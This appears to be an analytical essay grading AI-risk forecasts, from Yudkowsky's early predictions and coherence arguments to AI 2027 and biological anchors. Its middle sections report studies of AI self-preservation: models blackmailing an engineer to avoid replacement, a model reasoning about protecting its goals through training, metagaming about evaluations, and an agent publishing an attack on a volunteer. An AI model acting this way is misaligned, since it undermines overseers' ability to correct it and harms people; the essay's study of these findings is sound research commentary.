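Garfinkel instead suspects that Yudkowsky habitually holds dramatic views too confidently and overrates his own insights. Such a habit is worse than a bad premise because it would affect the present argument too. One way to tell them apart is to look for overconfidence in cases that don't depend on the shared premise, and two of Garfinkel's other complaints are about such cases.

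One of Garfinkel's complaints is that Yudkowsky treated the early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive when they had large gaps. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s. That estimate isn't extreme, and someone who admitted the gaps could reach it, so the complaint depends mostly on how certain his writing sounded.

The other is about *coherence arguments*. Someone who prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a penny for each swap and end up with the original fruit and less money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy a few consistency conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some number, called its *utility*. Yudkowsky opened an introductory talk in 2016 with an argument of this kind. He argued that a very capable AI would not let itself be exploited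 like the person swapping fruit, so we should expect it to act like a utility maximiser. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* explains why this would be alarming. An agent that maximises utility usually has a reason to control anything that could help it, potentially all the resources in the universe. Even agents with compatible goals, such as making everything red and making everything a cube, will come into conflict if there isn't enough energy for both.

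The AI researcher Rohin Shah objected that the theorem rules out almost nothing. A robot that only ever twitches also maximises utility if its utility is highest when it twitches, yet it has no use for the universe's resources. Garfinkel finds this convincing and notes that people don't make coherence arguments much anymore. But he says that the example counts against Yudkowsky only if the objection is right, and that he doesn't know how many researchers accept the objection. No event has refuted the argument. The evidence for a general habit of overconfidence is therefore weaker than the list of six complaints makes it look, though someone who finds Garfinkel's objections persuasive should think the habit fairly likely.

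The last complaint is that Yudkowsky has never taken this record into account. Defenders pointed out that he has disowned his early writings many times. Garfinkel had already mentioned this, and argued that Yudkowsky's account of his mistakes mainly explains why he took so long to see that a superintelligent AI would be dangerous, which is a different error from expecting to build one by 2010.

### Caveats, and Hanson's turn

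Garfinkel qualifies his list heavily, saying that Yudkowsky's full record would surely look better. He hadn't read some of the old documents properly, Yudkowsky hadn't had time to correct him, and he thought there was about a 50% chance he would eventually want to correct something. He repeats that Yudkowsky was only about twenty in 1999, though he thinks people's styles of thought at twenty are some evidence of how they will think later. He doesn't claim that his own record is better. He justifies choosing only failures by saying that Yudkowsky is already very widely respected and often draws attention to his own successes.

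Some of those successes are real. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky was mostly right in the Hanson debate when he argued that minds far better than ours are possible, and was more reasonable than Hanson on some points. Yudkowsky also made a better forecast than Christiano about AI and the Mathematical Olympiad. He took AI risk seriously decades before most of the people who now work on it. That is hard to score as a forecast, but it was surely a better guess than ignoring the risk.

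Hanson's record should be judged the same way. He argued that Yudkowsky underrated computing power and accumulated knowledge, which he called "content". This fits later events much better than Yudkowsky's basement scenario does. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand, and Garfinkel calls it a clear dead end. Hanson's broad premise, that an intelligent system needs a vast amount of knowledge, held up well. His narrower premise, that people would have to write that knowledge down for the system, failed because language models got it from text people had written for other reasons, which neither man foresaw.

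Ngo defended Yudkowsky's mixed record as normal for someone who makes big claims. He argued that people with cleaner records often lacked the early insights needed to make such claims, and that hindsight makes it hard to see how many foolish things the rest of us would have said in Yudkowsky's position. He also worried that readers who penalise everyone who thinks aloud will end up deferring to people who are themselves deferring to someone else.

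He is right that a miss by an original thinker is less surprising, and so less damaging, than the same miss by someone who only makes easy forecasts. But this defends the thinker, not a failed premise, which is just as false when an original thinker holds it. Originality also doesn't require high probabilities. Yudkowsky could have described the brain in the basement and given it a 20% probability, and the idea would have been just as new.

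### What survives in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky makes his present case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. The title is a conditional claim with no date, so the missed dates of 2008 and 2010 don't bear on it.

| Old forecast or argument | Premise that failed or is in dispute | Does the book need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology by 2010 | Only a small design is missing | No. A superintelligence would need some physical means of beating humanity, but no particular technology by any particular date |
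| Human-level AI from his own team | A few people with the right theory can write one | No. The book describes AI that companies grow by training, which nobody fully understands |
| Sudden take-off | Insight matters far more than computing power, and one project leaves all the others behind | Not the part about computing power, but perhaps some of the suddenness |
| Coherence arguments | A capable AI must act like a utility maximiser | Probably not. The book argues that training an AI to succeed at hard tasks will make it act as if it wants things |

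In the second row, the book almost reverses Yudkowsky's 2001 position. He thought then that he understood intelligence well enough to build it, but the book argues that much of the danger is that nobody does.

The 2008 forecast about take-off is hard to judge because it combined claims that can fail separately. It was wrong about computing power, which turned out to matter a great deal. Its claim that one project will leave the others behind looks doubtful for now because, as Sacks noted, the leading models were closely clustered. But nobody has seen what happens once an AI can do all the research needed to improve itself.

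People disagree about whether the argument for extinction needs a sudden take-off. Garfinkel thinks the classic versions needed one. He cites a list of claims that Yudkowsky put to the economist Bryan Caplan in 2016, which included the possibility that AI would gain capability very rapidly. He also cites Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which discusses fast take-off before most of the other premises. A defender of the classic arguments answered that they work with any take-off lasting between a week and ten years.

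The new book set off the same dispute over whether the core argument depends on sudden take-off. Clara Collier reviewed the book in the magazine Asterisk, and *Contra Collier on IABIED* called her review disappointing. One reader who joined the discussion said the book had shown how little the core argument depends on sudden take-off. Another objected that without it, humanity would not have "only one chance" to get a superintelligence right, because people could learn from the failures of slightly weaker systems. Similarly, a commenter on *The Problem*, MIRI's separate introduction to the extinction threat, thought that its overall case still depended on very fast take-off. Lawfare's review of the book listed three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: what will happen before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing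 humanity.

The present argument probably needs a weaker premise than the old one. It requires that the first AI able to defeat humanity be different enough from earlier ones that the lessons learned on them fail, but not that output explode within days. A sudden take-off would make that difference very likely, and a gradual one would leave it uncertain.

Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a reader thinks the argument for catastrophe is 80% likely to be sound if take-off is sudden and 30% likely if it is gradual. If she thought a sudden take-off 60% likely, she should think the argument 60% likely to be sound. If the events since 2008 lower her probability of a sudden take-off to 30%, the argument's probability falls to 45%. The old miss therefore reduces that probability by a quarter, which is considerably more than the argument's defenders tend to allow and much less than its critics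 would like.

### Did GPT-4 refute an older argument?

An old essay by Yudkowsky describes a person who wishes for their mother to get out of a burning building. A genie that takes wishes literally might throw her out. The person also wanted her alive and unburned, along with many other things the wish left out. Yudkowsky concluded that human values are too complicated to fit into a simple instruction.

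By 2023, GPT-4 could answer most ethical questions sensibly and usually did what people meant when they gave it instructions. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger should therefore consider alignment easier than they once did. By Barnett's summary, they replied that critics had misunderstood, and that the difficulty had always been making an AI care about human values, not making it understand them. Bensinger had made this point years earlier in an essay titled "The genie knows, but doesn't care".

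Barnett agreed that MIRI had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people. His claim was about *value identification*, MIRI's term for having a function that people can consult to find out how good any outcome is. An AI might understand human values perfectly and still be useless as a guide to them, because it could lie or say nothing. Barnett argued that MIRI had expected value identification to be hard too, and that GPT-4 had made substantial progress toward doing it about as reliably as an ordinary person.

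Barnett had some good evidence. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he told the story of Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*, who enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and floods the room, and called it "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. The first difficulty he described was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. As Barnett reads Bensinger's essay, its genie cares too much about the literal goal its makers gave it and not about what they intended.

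MIRI's side has evidence too. In its 2017 research agenda, MIRI warned that understanding what people intended would not by itself make an AI want to do it, just as humans know that evolution "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. It also said that nobody could write out a person's full intentions by hand, but that a machine might learn them from data, as machines learn to recognise cats. Language models have more or less done this. Soares remembers people arguing that of course an AI could read Wikipedia and figure out what humans value, and that the hard part was making it care. He has also said that most of the problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal at all.

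This was partly a misreading, partly a failed prediction and partly a later change of emphasis. The misreading is that MIRI expected superintelligent AI to be ignorant of human values. The failed prediction was that AI wouldn't become so skilled with language so early. Bensinger said that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected it to reach the level of GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match humans at science in general. In 2010 Yudkowsky had applauded a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Understanding sentences came first by a wide margin, so researchers had a usable, if imperfect, account of human values long before there was a superintelligence to worry about.

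The change of emphasis is harder to prove, because none of the old statements came with a probability. One reader thought that nearly everyone in the field had changed their mind between about 2007 and 2023, and that the defensive replies to Barnett hid this. Another complained that Yudkowsky now says the wishing essay makes a narrow point about how complex human values are, when it reads like a parable about AI. A year later, Barnett regretted his wording and restated his point as one about behaviour. He said that around 2015 many people expected a general AI to follow a slightly faulty goal to its literal extreme, and that language models don't usually do that.

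How far MIRI should have raised its estimate of success depends on how much of the difficulty it had assigned to identifying values. Someone who gave identifying values and making an AI care about them a 50% chance each would have put the chance of achieving both at 25%, and should raise that to 50% on learning that the first is solved. But someone who thought identification was 99% likely to succeed, and put the chance of making an AI care at 25%, should move only from 24.75% to 25%. Barnett's quotations make it hard to believe that MIRI held the second position in 2016, but they don't show that it gave identification a 50% chance.

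The present argument rests on the claim about caring, which the evidence from GPT-4 didn't settle. A model that behaves well may have good aims, or it may have learned that good behaviour is rewarded. Some defenders also hold that small errors in a goal matter more as an AI gets better at pursuing it, so an account of human values that is good enough for GPT-4 would not be good enough for a superintelligence. Barnett thinks this sets a much higher standard than the old essays did. He seems to be right about the essays, but the defenders' claim could still be true.

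### Predictions that came true

People who worry about AI also point to how AI systems have recently behaved as proof that they were right. These successes need the same checks as the failures. A critic should ask what someone predicted beforehand, how specifically, whether people with other views would have predicted it too, and how many other dangers the forecaster listed. If someone names twenty independent ways that AI could go wrong, each with a 20% chance of happening, at least one will happen about 99% of the time, and commentators rarely go back to count the ones that didn't.

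One of the older predictions, which Stephen Omohundro argued for in 2008, is that almost any AI with a goal would resist changes to that goal, because a changed AI would no longer pursue the original one. In 2019 Hubinger and several colleagues worked out how this might happen in machine learning. A system might behave well during training so that training wouldn't change its goals, then pursue those goals afterwards. They wrote that the system would have to care about what happens after the current round of training, understand that training is shaping it, and expect the threat of modification to end at some point.

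*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes something that resembles part of this. Højmark and Newman work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In transcripts of routine tests, they found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would shape future models. For example, it might consider that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and factor this into its decision. Nobody had tried to provoke such reasoning, and the test scenarios didn't mention training or future models.

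This is a success for the earlier argument, which described the reasoning years before a model produced it, but the match is only partial. The model appeared to think its developers wanted the goals it was protecting, and in the example above it was trying to avoid becoming worse. A person who decides not to tell a first lie, for fear of getting used to lying, reasons in much the same way. Højmark and Newman point out that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them.

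The likely cause also differs from the one Omohundro proposed, since he derived goal protection from the logic of having a goal. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the behaviour arose from *metagaming*, in which a model reasons at length about how it is being tested or rewarded. OpenAI has described metagaming in its own models too. By the end of a period of capabilities training, the models' reasoning about tests had become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model believed it was in a safety evaluation. A model might also recognise the evaluation but guess wrongly which behaviour it rewards.

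People with rival views could also have predicted some of this. Language models learn from text, including a great deal of internet text about AI systems that scheme to protect their goals, so someone who thinks of the models as imitators would expect them to produce such reasoning now and then. Suppose a finding like Apollo's by 2026 had a 60% chance under the goal-protection view, 40% under the imitation view, and 5% under the view that language models can't reason about their own situation. These numbers are guesses, because none of the views' supporters wrote one down. The finding then favours goal protection over imitation by only 1.5 to 1, but over the third view by 12 to 1. It is evidence against the view that the whole idea was science fiction, but it does much less to settle the argument among people who took the idea seriously.

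### Blackmail, and training that carries over

Another old prediction is that an AI with a goal would resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* put models in invented office scenarios where an AI was about to be replaced or prevented from doing its job. The models preferred ethical options when they were available, but when the experimenters removed them all, the models consistently chose to cause harm rather than fail, and some blackmailed an engineer.

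In one scenario the model wrote that being decommissioned "would permanently end that capability", meaning its ability to serve its goal, which is almost word for word what the older argument predicted. But in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give an explanation that fits the imitation view better. They think Claude treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in the stories it was trained on. In one set of tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The name shouldn't matter if the logic of pursuing a goal were the whole explanation.

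They also trained models on fictional stories in which an AI behaves admirably. The stories weren't about blackmail, but training on a large set of them, along with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Someone warning about AI risk might reply that this training only hid a tendency that would return in a more capable model. That is possible, but it is a new claim and needs its own evidence.

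The study also bears on another part of the pessimists' case. Yudkowsky and Soares expect good behaviour learned in training to break down in situations unlike the training. Kutasov and colleagues first tried the obvious remedy of training Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in scenarios very like the tests. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also had the AI explain its values, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%.

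They then trained the model on ordinary conversations much less like the tests, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. Claude was in no danger and had no decisions to make. This worked as well with 3 million tokens (a token is a short piece of text) as the other method had with 85 million, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of safety tests. The improvement from the documents about Claude's principles lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. So at least some alignment training carries over to new situations.

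Pessimists can find support in the same paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios close to the tests, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Someone who thinks that training often hides a symptom would expect this result. Kutasov and colleagues say that they can't rule out scenarios in which Claude would do serious harm, and that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligent AI. Anthropic was also evaluating its own work. When Anthropic (2026) searched for misaligned behaviour that summer in simulations with frontier models from six companies, including itself, it still found failures. It also cited a real case in which an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a software project.

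Neither side said beforehand how well this kind of training would carry over, so neither can claim much of a victory. People who expected language models to pick up a general character from training should have given the result a fairly high probability. Yudkowsky and Soares could have given it a moderate one, because their forecast is about AI far more capable than Claude Sonnet 4, and they can accept that weaker systems generalise well. The result is therefore weak evidence against them. For the same reason, good behaviour from today's models could never count strongly against their view, which is a reason to ask them what results would count strongly before a superintelligence exists.

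Two experiments would separate the views better. Researchers could train a model on text with every story and essay about scheming AIs removed, and see whether it still reasons about protecting its goals. The imitation view implies that it mostly won't, and Omohundro's argument implies that a capable enough model will. Researchers could also tell a model that its developers have changed their minds about one of its goals. A model that aims to do what its developers want should give up the goal, while one that is protecting the goal itself should try to keep it. Forecasters on each side could write down their probabilities for the results beforehand.

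## Judging a forecast that extends a trend

People who forecast by extending trends can estimate in advance how wrong they are likely to be. They can apply the same rule to past data on transistors, solar panels and vinyl chloride, starting from any year with good records, and measure how far off it usually is. A new miss is a reason to doubt the rule only if it is larger than the usual error. An argument about superintelligence yields one forecast, so if that forecast fails, there is little to compare the failure with.

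Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies. They pretended to be at some date in the past, measured how fast a cost had been falling over the previous five years, extended the trend by up to twenty years, and compared it with what happened. They did this more than 6,000 times. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a steady amount plus a random shock. If the shocks have a standard deviation of s, and the forecaster fits the trend to m years of data and looks t years ahead, the variance of the error is roughly

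s² × (t + t²/m).

The t term represents accumulated shocks, since a surprise this year shifts the starting point for every later year. The t²/m term represents error in the estimated rate of improvement, and even a small error throws the forecast off more the further ahead it goes. When a forecast extends further ahead than the data go back, the second term is larger.

For computer hardware, s was between 0.24 and 0.38. With s = 0.3, ten years of data and a forecast five years ahead, the variance is 0.09 × 7.5 = 0.675. Its square root is 0.82, and e^0.82 is about 2.3, so the cost will typically differ from the forecast by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. The forecast should be off by at least a factor of 2 about 40% of the time. Because misses this large are common even when the method works as expected, anyone who would abandon it after one such miss would eventually do so regardless.

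Actual squared errors were about twice what the simple formula implies, because one surprisingly bad year tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond's correction for this raises the typical error in the example to a factor of about 2.9. Errors of a factor of 2 or more then occur about half the time. Errors of a factor of 10 or more occur only about 3% of the time, so one of those would be a good reason to think the trend had broken. If the cost is falling by 40% a year, as it did for transistors, a factor of 2.9 is about two years of progress, so a price forecast for five years from now could easily arrive in three years or seven.

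Technologies that improve faster are less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than any other in the data, with s = 0.83, and by the same calculation a five-year forecast of it would typically be off by a factor of 19. AI is improving very fast, so people should probably expect large errors in forecasts about it too.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They knew which ones to drop because they had the whole record, which a forecaster at the time would have lacked. They report that their basic results don't depend on which technologies they include, but their error rates are still safest to use for something that is plainly improving.

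Experts don't necessarily do better. Farmer and Lafond mention that for decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, found that trend methods beat expert judgement on energy technologies, though both underestimated progress in almost every case. (Simple trend rules have also matched human forecasters on questions about AI.)

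Agreement between two trend methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Moore's law extrapolates costs over time, while Wright's law relates them to how much of a technology people have produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one method's forecast is too high, the other's usually is too, and by a similar amount. If a forecaster used both methods and both missed, the two misses should therefore count as little more than one.

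### AI 2027 and its grades

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*. It is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over programming at the leading company in early 2027, speeds up the company's research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The story includes figures for test scores, revenue and computing power, so readers can grade it, while most stories about the future are too vague for that.

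In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each measure, they compared the pace of events with the pace in the scenario. Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
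| OpenAI's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI worth $500 billion | By June 2025 | By October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The SWE-bench miss is worse than it looks because the best score was already 72% when the scenario came out. The scenario predicted a gain of 13 points, and the actual gain was 2.5. But people in a separate forecasting survey also guessed too high, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two, whereas the scenario's figure for OpenAI's revenue was only slightly too low. So a reader who loses confidence in the scenario over SWE-bench has little reason to trust the survey more.

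The grade for *time horizons* depends on what counts as the forecast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the longest coding task AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. At an 80% success rate, this horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecast's model. But the published graph contained an error and showed faster growth, and the horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace shown there. The first figure is probably the better test of how well the forecasters understood AI, though the second is fairer for judging what they told the public, who saw the graph.

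The AI Futures Project's predictions did worst on *uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, mainly because the project had overestimated it from the start. METR later ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers took longer when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. By the end of 2025, the project thought uplift had only reached about the level it had originally assumed for the beginning of the year. Replying to a reader, it said that this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh, since uplift had risen significantly during the year. That is a reasonable complaint if the grade is meant to measure how fast uplift grew, but an error in the starting level also makes the forecast wrong about when uplift will reach a given level.

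The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. This choice made them look worse, which is some reason to trust it.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise came from removing some old predictions, including those about benchmark scores in mid-2025, where the SWE-bench prediction had done so badly. Removing them makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but it means that the two grades alone don't show that AI sped up. The project also admitted to new misses. The scenario had the leading company secure against sophisticated criminal hackers, and it had China centralising its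 AI projects in mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. The project had published no later grading by late November.

Whether 65% is a bad miss depends on how noisy AI progress is. If a quantity was forecast to grow eightfold in a year but grew at 65% of the expected speed, it grew a little under fourfold, and the forecast was too high by a factor of about 2. That is less than the typical one-year error for a technology as erratic as DNA sequencing, but more than twice the typical error, on a logarithmic scale, for a technology as steady as computer hardware. Nobody has measured the noise in AI progress over enough years to say which comparison is better. Either way, 65% counts much more against the forecast that AI would stall in 2025 than against the scenario.

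### Turning a miss into a speed

A forecaster can use a miss on a trend to correct the next forecast. AI 2027 began in April 2025 and had AI taking over programming around January 2027, 21 months later. At 65% of the predicted speed, that would take 21 / 0.65, or about 32 months, moving the date to December 2027. The same correction moves superintelligence from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower future growth in computing power and research staff, which moved programming to mid-2028 and superintelligence to mid-2030.

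Disagreements over the grade make a fairly small difference to the forecast. If the right pace is 90%, the simple calculation gives March 2027 instead of December, a difference of nine months. However, the correction assumes that events are following the scenario's path at a different speed. If AI companies' revenue runs ahead of the scenario while uplift lags far behind it, no single speed describes both, and the average may not help much in predicting either.

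Kokotajlo and Lifland have moved their dates in both directions. They never thought the scenario's date was an even bet, and when the scenario came out, Eli Lifland's median date for AI that could replace the best programmers was 2030. Their dates slipped during 2025, and by January 2026 Kokotajlo expected this kind of AI in late 2029 and Lifland in early 2032. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, because they now estimated that time horizons were doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half, and because coding agents had become much more useful in practice. In August they moved the dates slightly earlier again.

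Revisions like these should worry a reader only if they are predictable. If someone's date for human-level AI slips by a year every year, readers can predict the next slip, and the forecaster should have predicted it too. The AI Futures dates moved later for about a year and then earlier by a year and a half, so anyone who expected them to keep slipping would have been wrong.

### Who does the grading

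Kokotajlo and Lifland chose which of their predictions to grade, estimated the answers nobody could measure, and decided how to average the results. They published a spreadsheet of their quantitative predictions, so readers can check much of this, but not the uplift estimates, which are educated guesses. In August they also announced that their dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and said they had been unclear about this before. That is a sensible thing to forecast, but if a government now slows AI down, they can say a missed date doesn't count. The condition should apply only to forecasts made after August.

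Outside graders have not been stricter. *Checking in on AI-2027*, from the autumn of 2025, called the scenario's predictions for the middle of that year "substantially vindicated" and put events about one month behind. Another outsider runs a tracker of 53 of the scenario's predictions. In 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind, while 13 were only starting to show and 9 were not yet testable. Counting the first three groups as successes gives 27 out of 53, or 51%, but 27 out of 31, or 87%, among predictions with a clear status. The tracker isn't fully independent, because it uses the authors' own grades as a reference point where it can.

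Another check came from FutureSearch, whose forecasters had helped with the original timelines but disagreed with them. They had found the scenario farfetched and expected superhuman coders in 2032. Their *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved this to 2031, largely because of "an unnerving number of parallels" between the story and the news. Some of the parallels are good. The scenario has an AI become a capable hacker as a side effect of learning to program, and Anthropic said much the same of its Mythos model, which found thousands of serious software flaws. Other parallels are weak. In the story, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their jobs or influence at the leading company. FutureSearch matched this with the US government declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but that happened to a whole company, for different reasons, and a judge then blocked it. Anyone comparing a long story with a year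 of news would find some resemblances, even if the story had been guesswork.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, is the other forecast of this kind that has often been graded. Aschenbrenner, who had also worked at OpenAI, thought it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Two years later, an outside scorecard rated three of his eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The three on track were that models would outperform college graduates at much knowledge work, that *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for more efficient algorithms) would keep growing at about the same rate, and that investment would soar. Investment grew even faster than he expected, but revenue was behind his forecast.

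The one forecast that the grader called wrong was that openly available models would fade while American companies kept their secrets and their lead. By mid-2026 the best open Chinese models were only three to six months behind. A commenter objected that the companies' lead was still valuable, and the grader agreed that the forecast had not missed by a huge margin. Unlike the forecasts that were on track, this one was based on an argument about what secrecy could achieve rather than on a measured trend. Much of the essay's advice on national security depends on this forecast. Aschenbrenner was right about computing power, but that shows a different skill from the one his national security advice requires.

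### The linking premise

A trend alone doesn't predict the event that people care about. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete, so a forecaster who uses that trend to predict when AI will replace programmers must also assume what task length would be enough to replace them. That assumption is the *linking premise*.

Suppose AI can now do coding tasks that take a person one hour. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, and a working year is 2,000 hours, the time until AI can replace programmers is:

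| Horizon needed | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 7.4 | 2.5 years | 3.4 years |
| One year of work | 11.0 | 3.7 years | 5.0 years |
| Three years of work | 12.6 | 4.2 years | 5.8 years |

People using this table could agree about the past and still give dates more than three years apart. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, this brings the date forward by about six months without any change in the trend. His experience with the new model may well have been good evidence, but the cut was a judgement, and his record of extending trends is little guide to how good such judgements are.

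By August, he and his colleagues had concluded that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be. Programmers might do something that success at test tasks doesn't measure, however long the tasks are. If so, the trend could continue indefinitely without reaching the goal.

They therefore began to rely more on uplift. Their simplest version assumes that the extra speed AI gives programmers, which is uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that full automation would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The linking premise matters less here, because if full automation needs an uplift of 32, as their more complicated model implies,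 it arrives only three and a half months later.

Present uplift is much harder to measure than time horizons. Anthropic's staff put it at about 4 in a survey in April 2026, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because keen AI users were less likely to take part. The calculation gives 13 months if present uplift is 4, but 44 months if it is 1.04. The new method therefore replaces a well-measured trend with a doubtful one, but the new trend has a better link to the outcome being forecast, so the method may still be an improvement.

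Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him about the same date. That agreement should raise a reader's confidence a little, but the same person chose the inputs for all three. The group admits it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, although its members tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs. As with Moore's law and Wright's law, the methods could easily all be wrong in the same direction.

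A linking premise can fail even if the trend holds. If METR's 80% horizon passes one year of work and AI companies still need human programmers, Kokotajlo's premise will have been wrong, however well he predicted the horizon. FutureSearch's forecasters studied the same models in 2025 but expected superhuman coders to arrive years later than he did, because of bottlenecks in research, companies' commercial incentives and government intervention. The grades so far mostly measure the progress AI has already made, so they don't settle this disagreement about how far it still has to go.

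### Biological anchors

The best-known trend forecast to go wrong is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and how fast the available computation was growing. The linking premise was the amount required, which she guessed in several ways that she called *biological anchors*. Some started from the computing power of a human brain, and one used all the computation that animals' nervous systems had performed during evolution. Her weighted average suggested that such an AI would arrive around the 2050s.

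Most forecasters now expect it much sooner. Alexander revisited the report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using a later comparison of its inputs with data from the research group Epoch. Cotra had been nearly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. But she assumed better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, and the real figure was 3.0. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, when she had expected 3.6-fold.

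A simplified version of Cotra's model shows how much this matters. By Alexander's account, effective compute had to grow by about twelve powers of ten. If it grows by a factor of 3.6 a year from 2020, it reaches that level in 2042. (Cotra's full model was more complicated and gave a later date.) If it grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, it gets there in 2032. Correcting only the figure for algorithms, and none of her other mistakes, gives 2033, so that figure accounts for nearly all of the difference. A later model based on hers gives 2030 when recalculated with Epoch's figures.

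Cotra's error came from extending the wrong trend, not from the ordinary bad luck that Farmer and Lafond measured. A gap between 3.0 and 1.3 times a year, sustained for six years, compounds to a factor of about 150, and shocks the size of those in computer hardware would almost never produce an error that large. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition models, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of about 1.7 times a year, but on a task that had become easy, and progress at the frontier was faster. She then lowered the figure because she thought progress would be slower on a broad task than on a narrow one. She acknowledged that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

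Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's report as a rough guide in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats the 2050s as a precise prediction. But Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast, so if that forecast is right, her bounds were wrong too.

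### Yudkowsky's critique

In 2021, Yudkowsky argued that the whole approach was mistaken. He thought nobody could learn from biology how much computation an AI needs, since people would build it differently, and that new methods would make the calculation irrelevant. He also expected AI sooner than Cotra did, reasoning that if existing methods weren't going to succeed until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones before then.

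Yudkowsky's conclusion has held up better than Cotra's, but his reasons have a mixed record. Alexander points out that progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation and has been fairly smooth and measurable, as Cotra had bet. No new method has yet made effective compute irrelevant. Yudkowsky's argument allowed for either quick success with existing methods or the invention of new ones, and the first seems to have happened. He deserves credit for saying in advance that Cotra's date was too late, though "before the 2050s" is a much easier forecast than a specific date.

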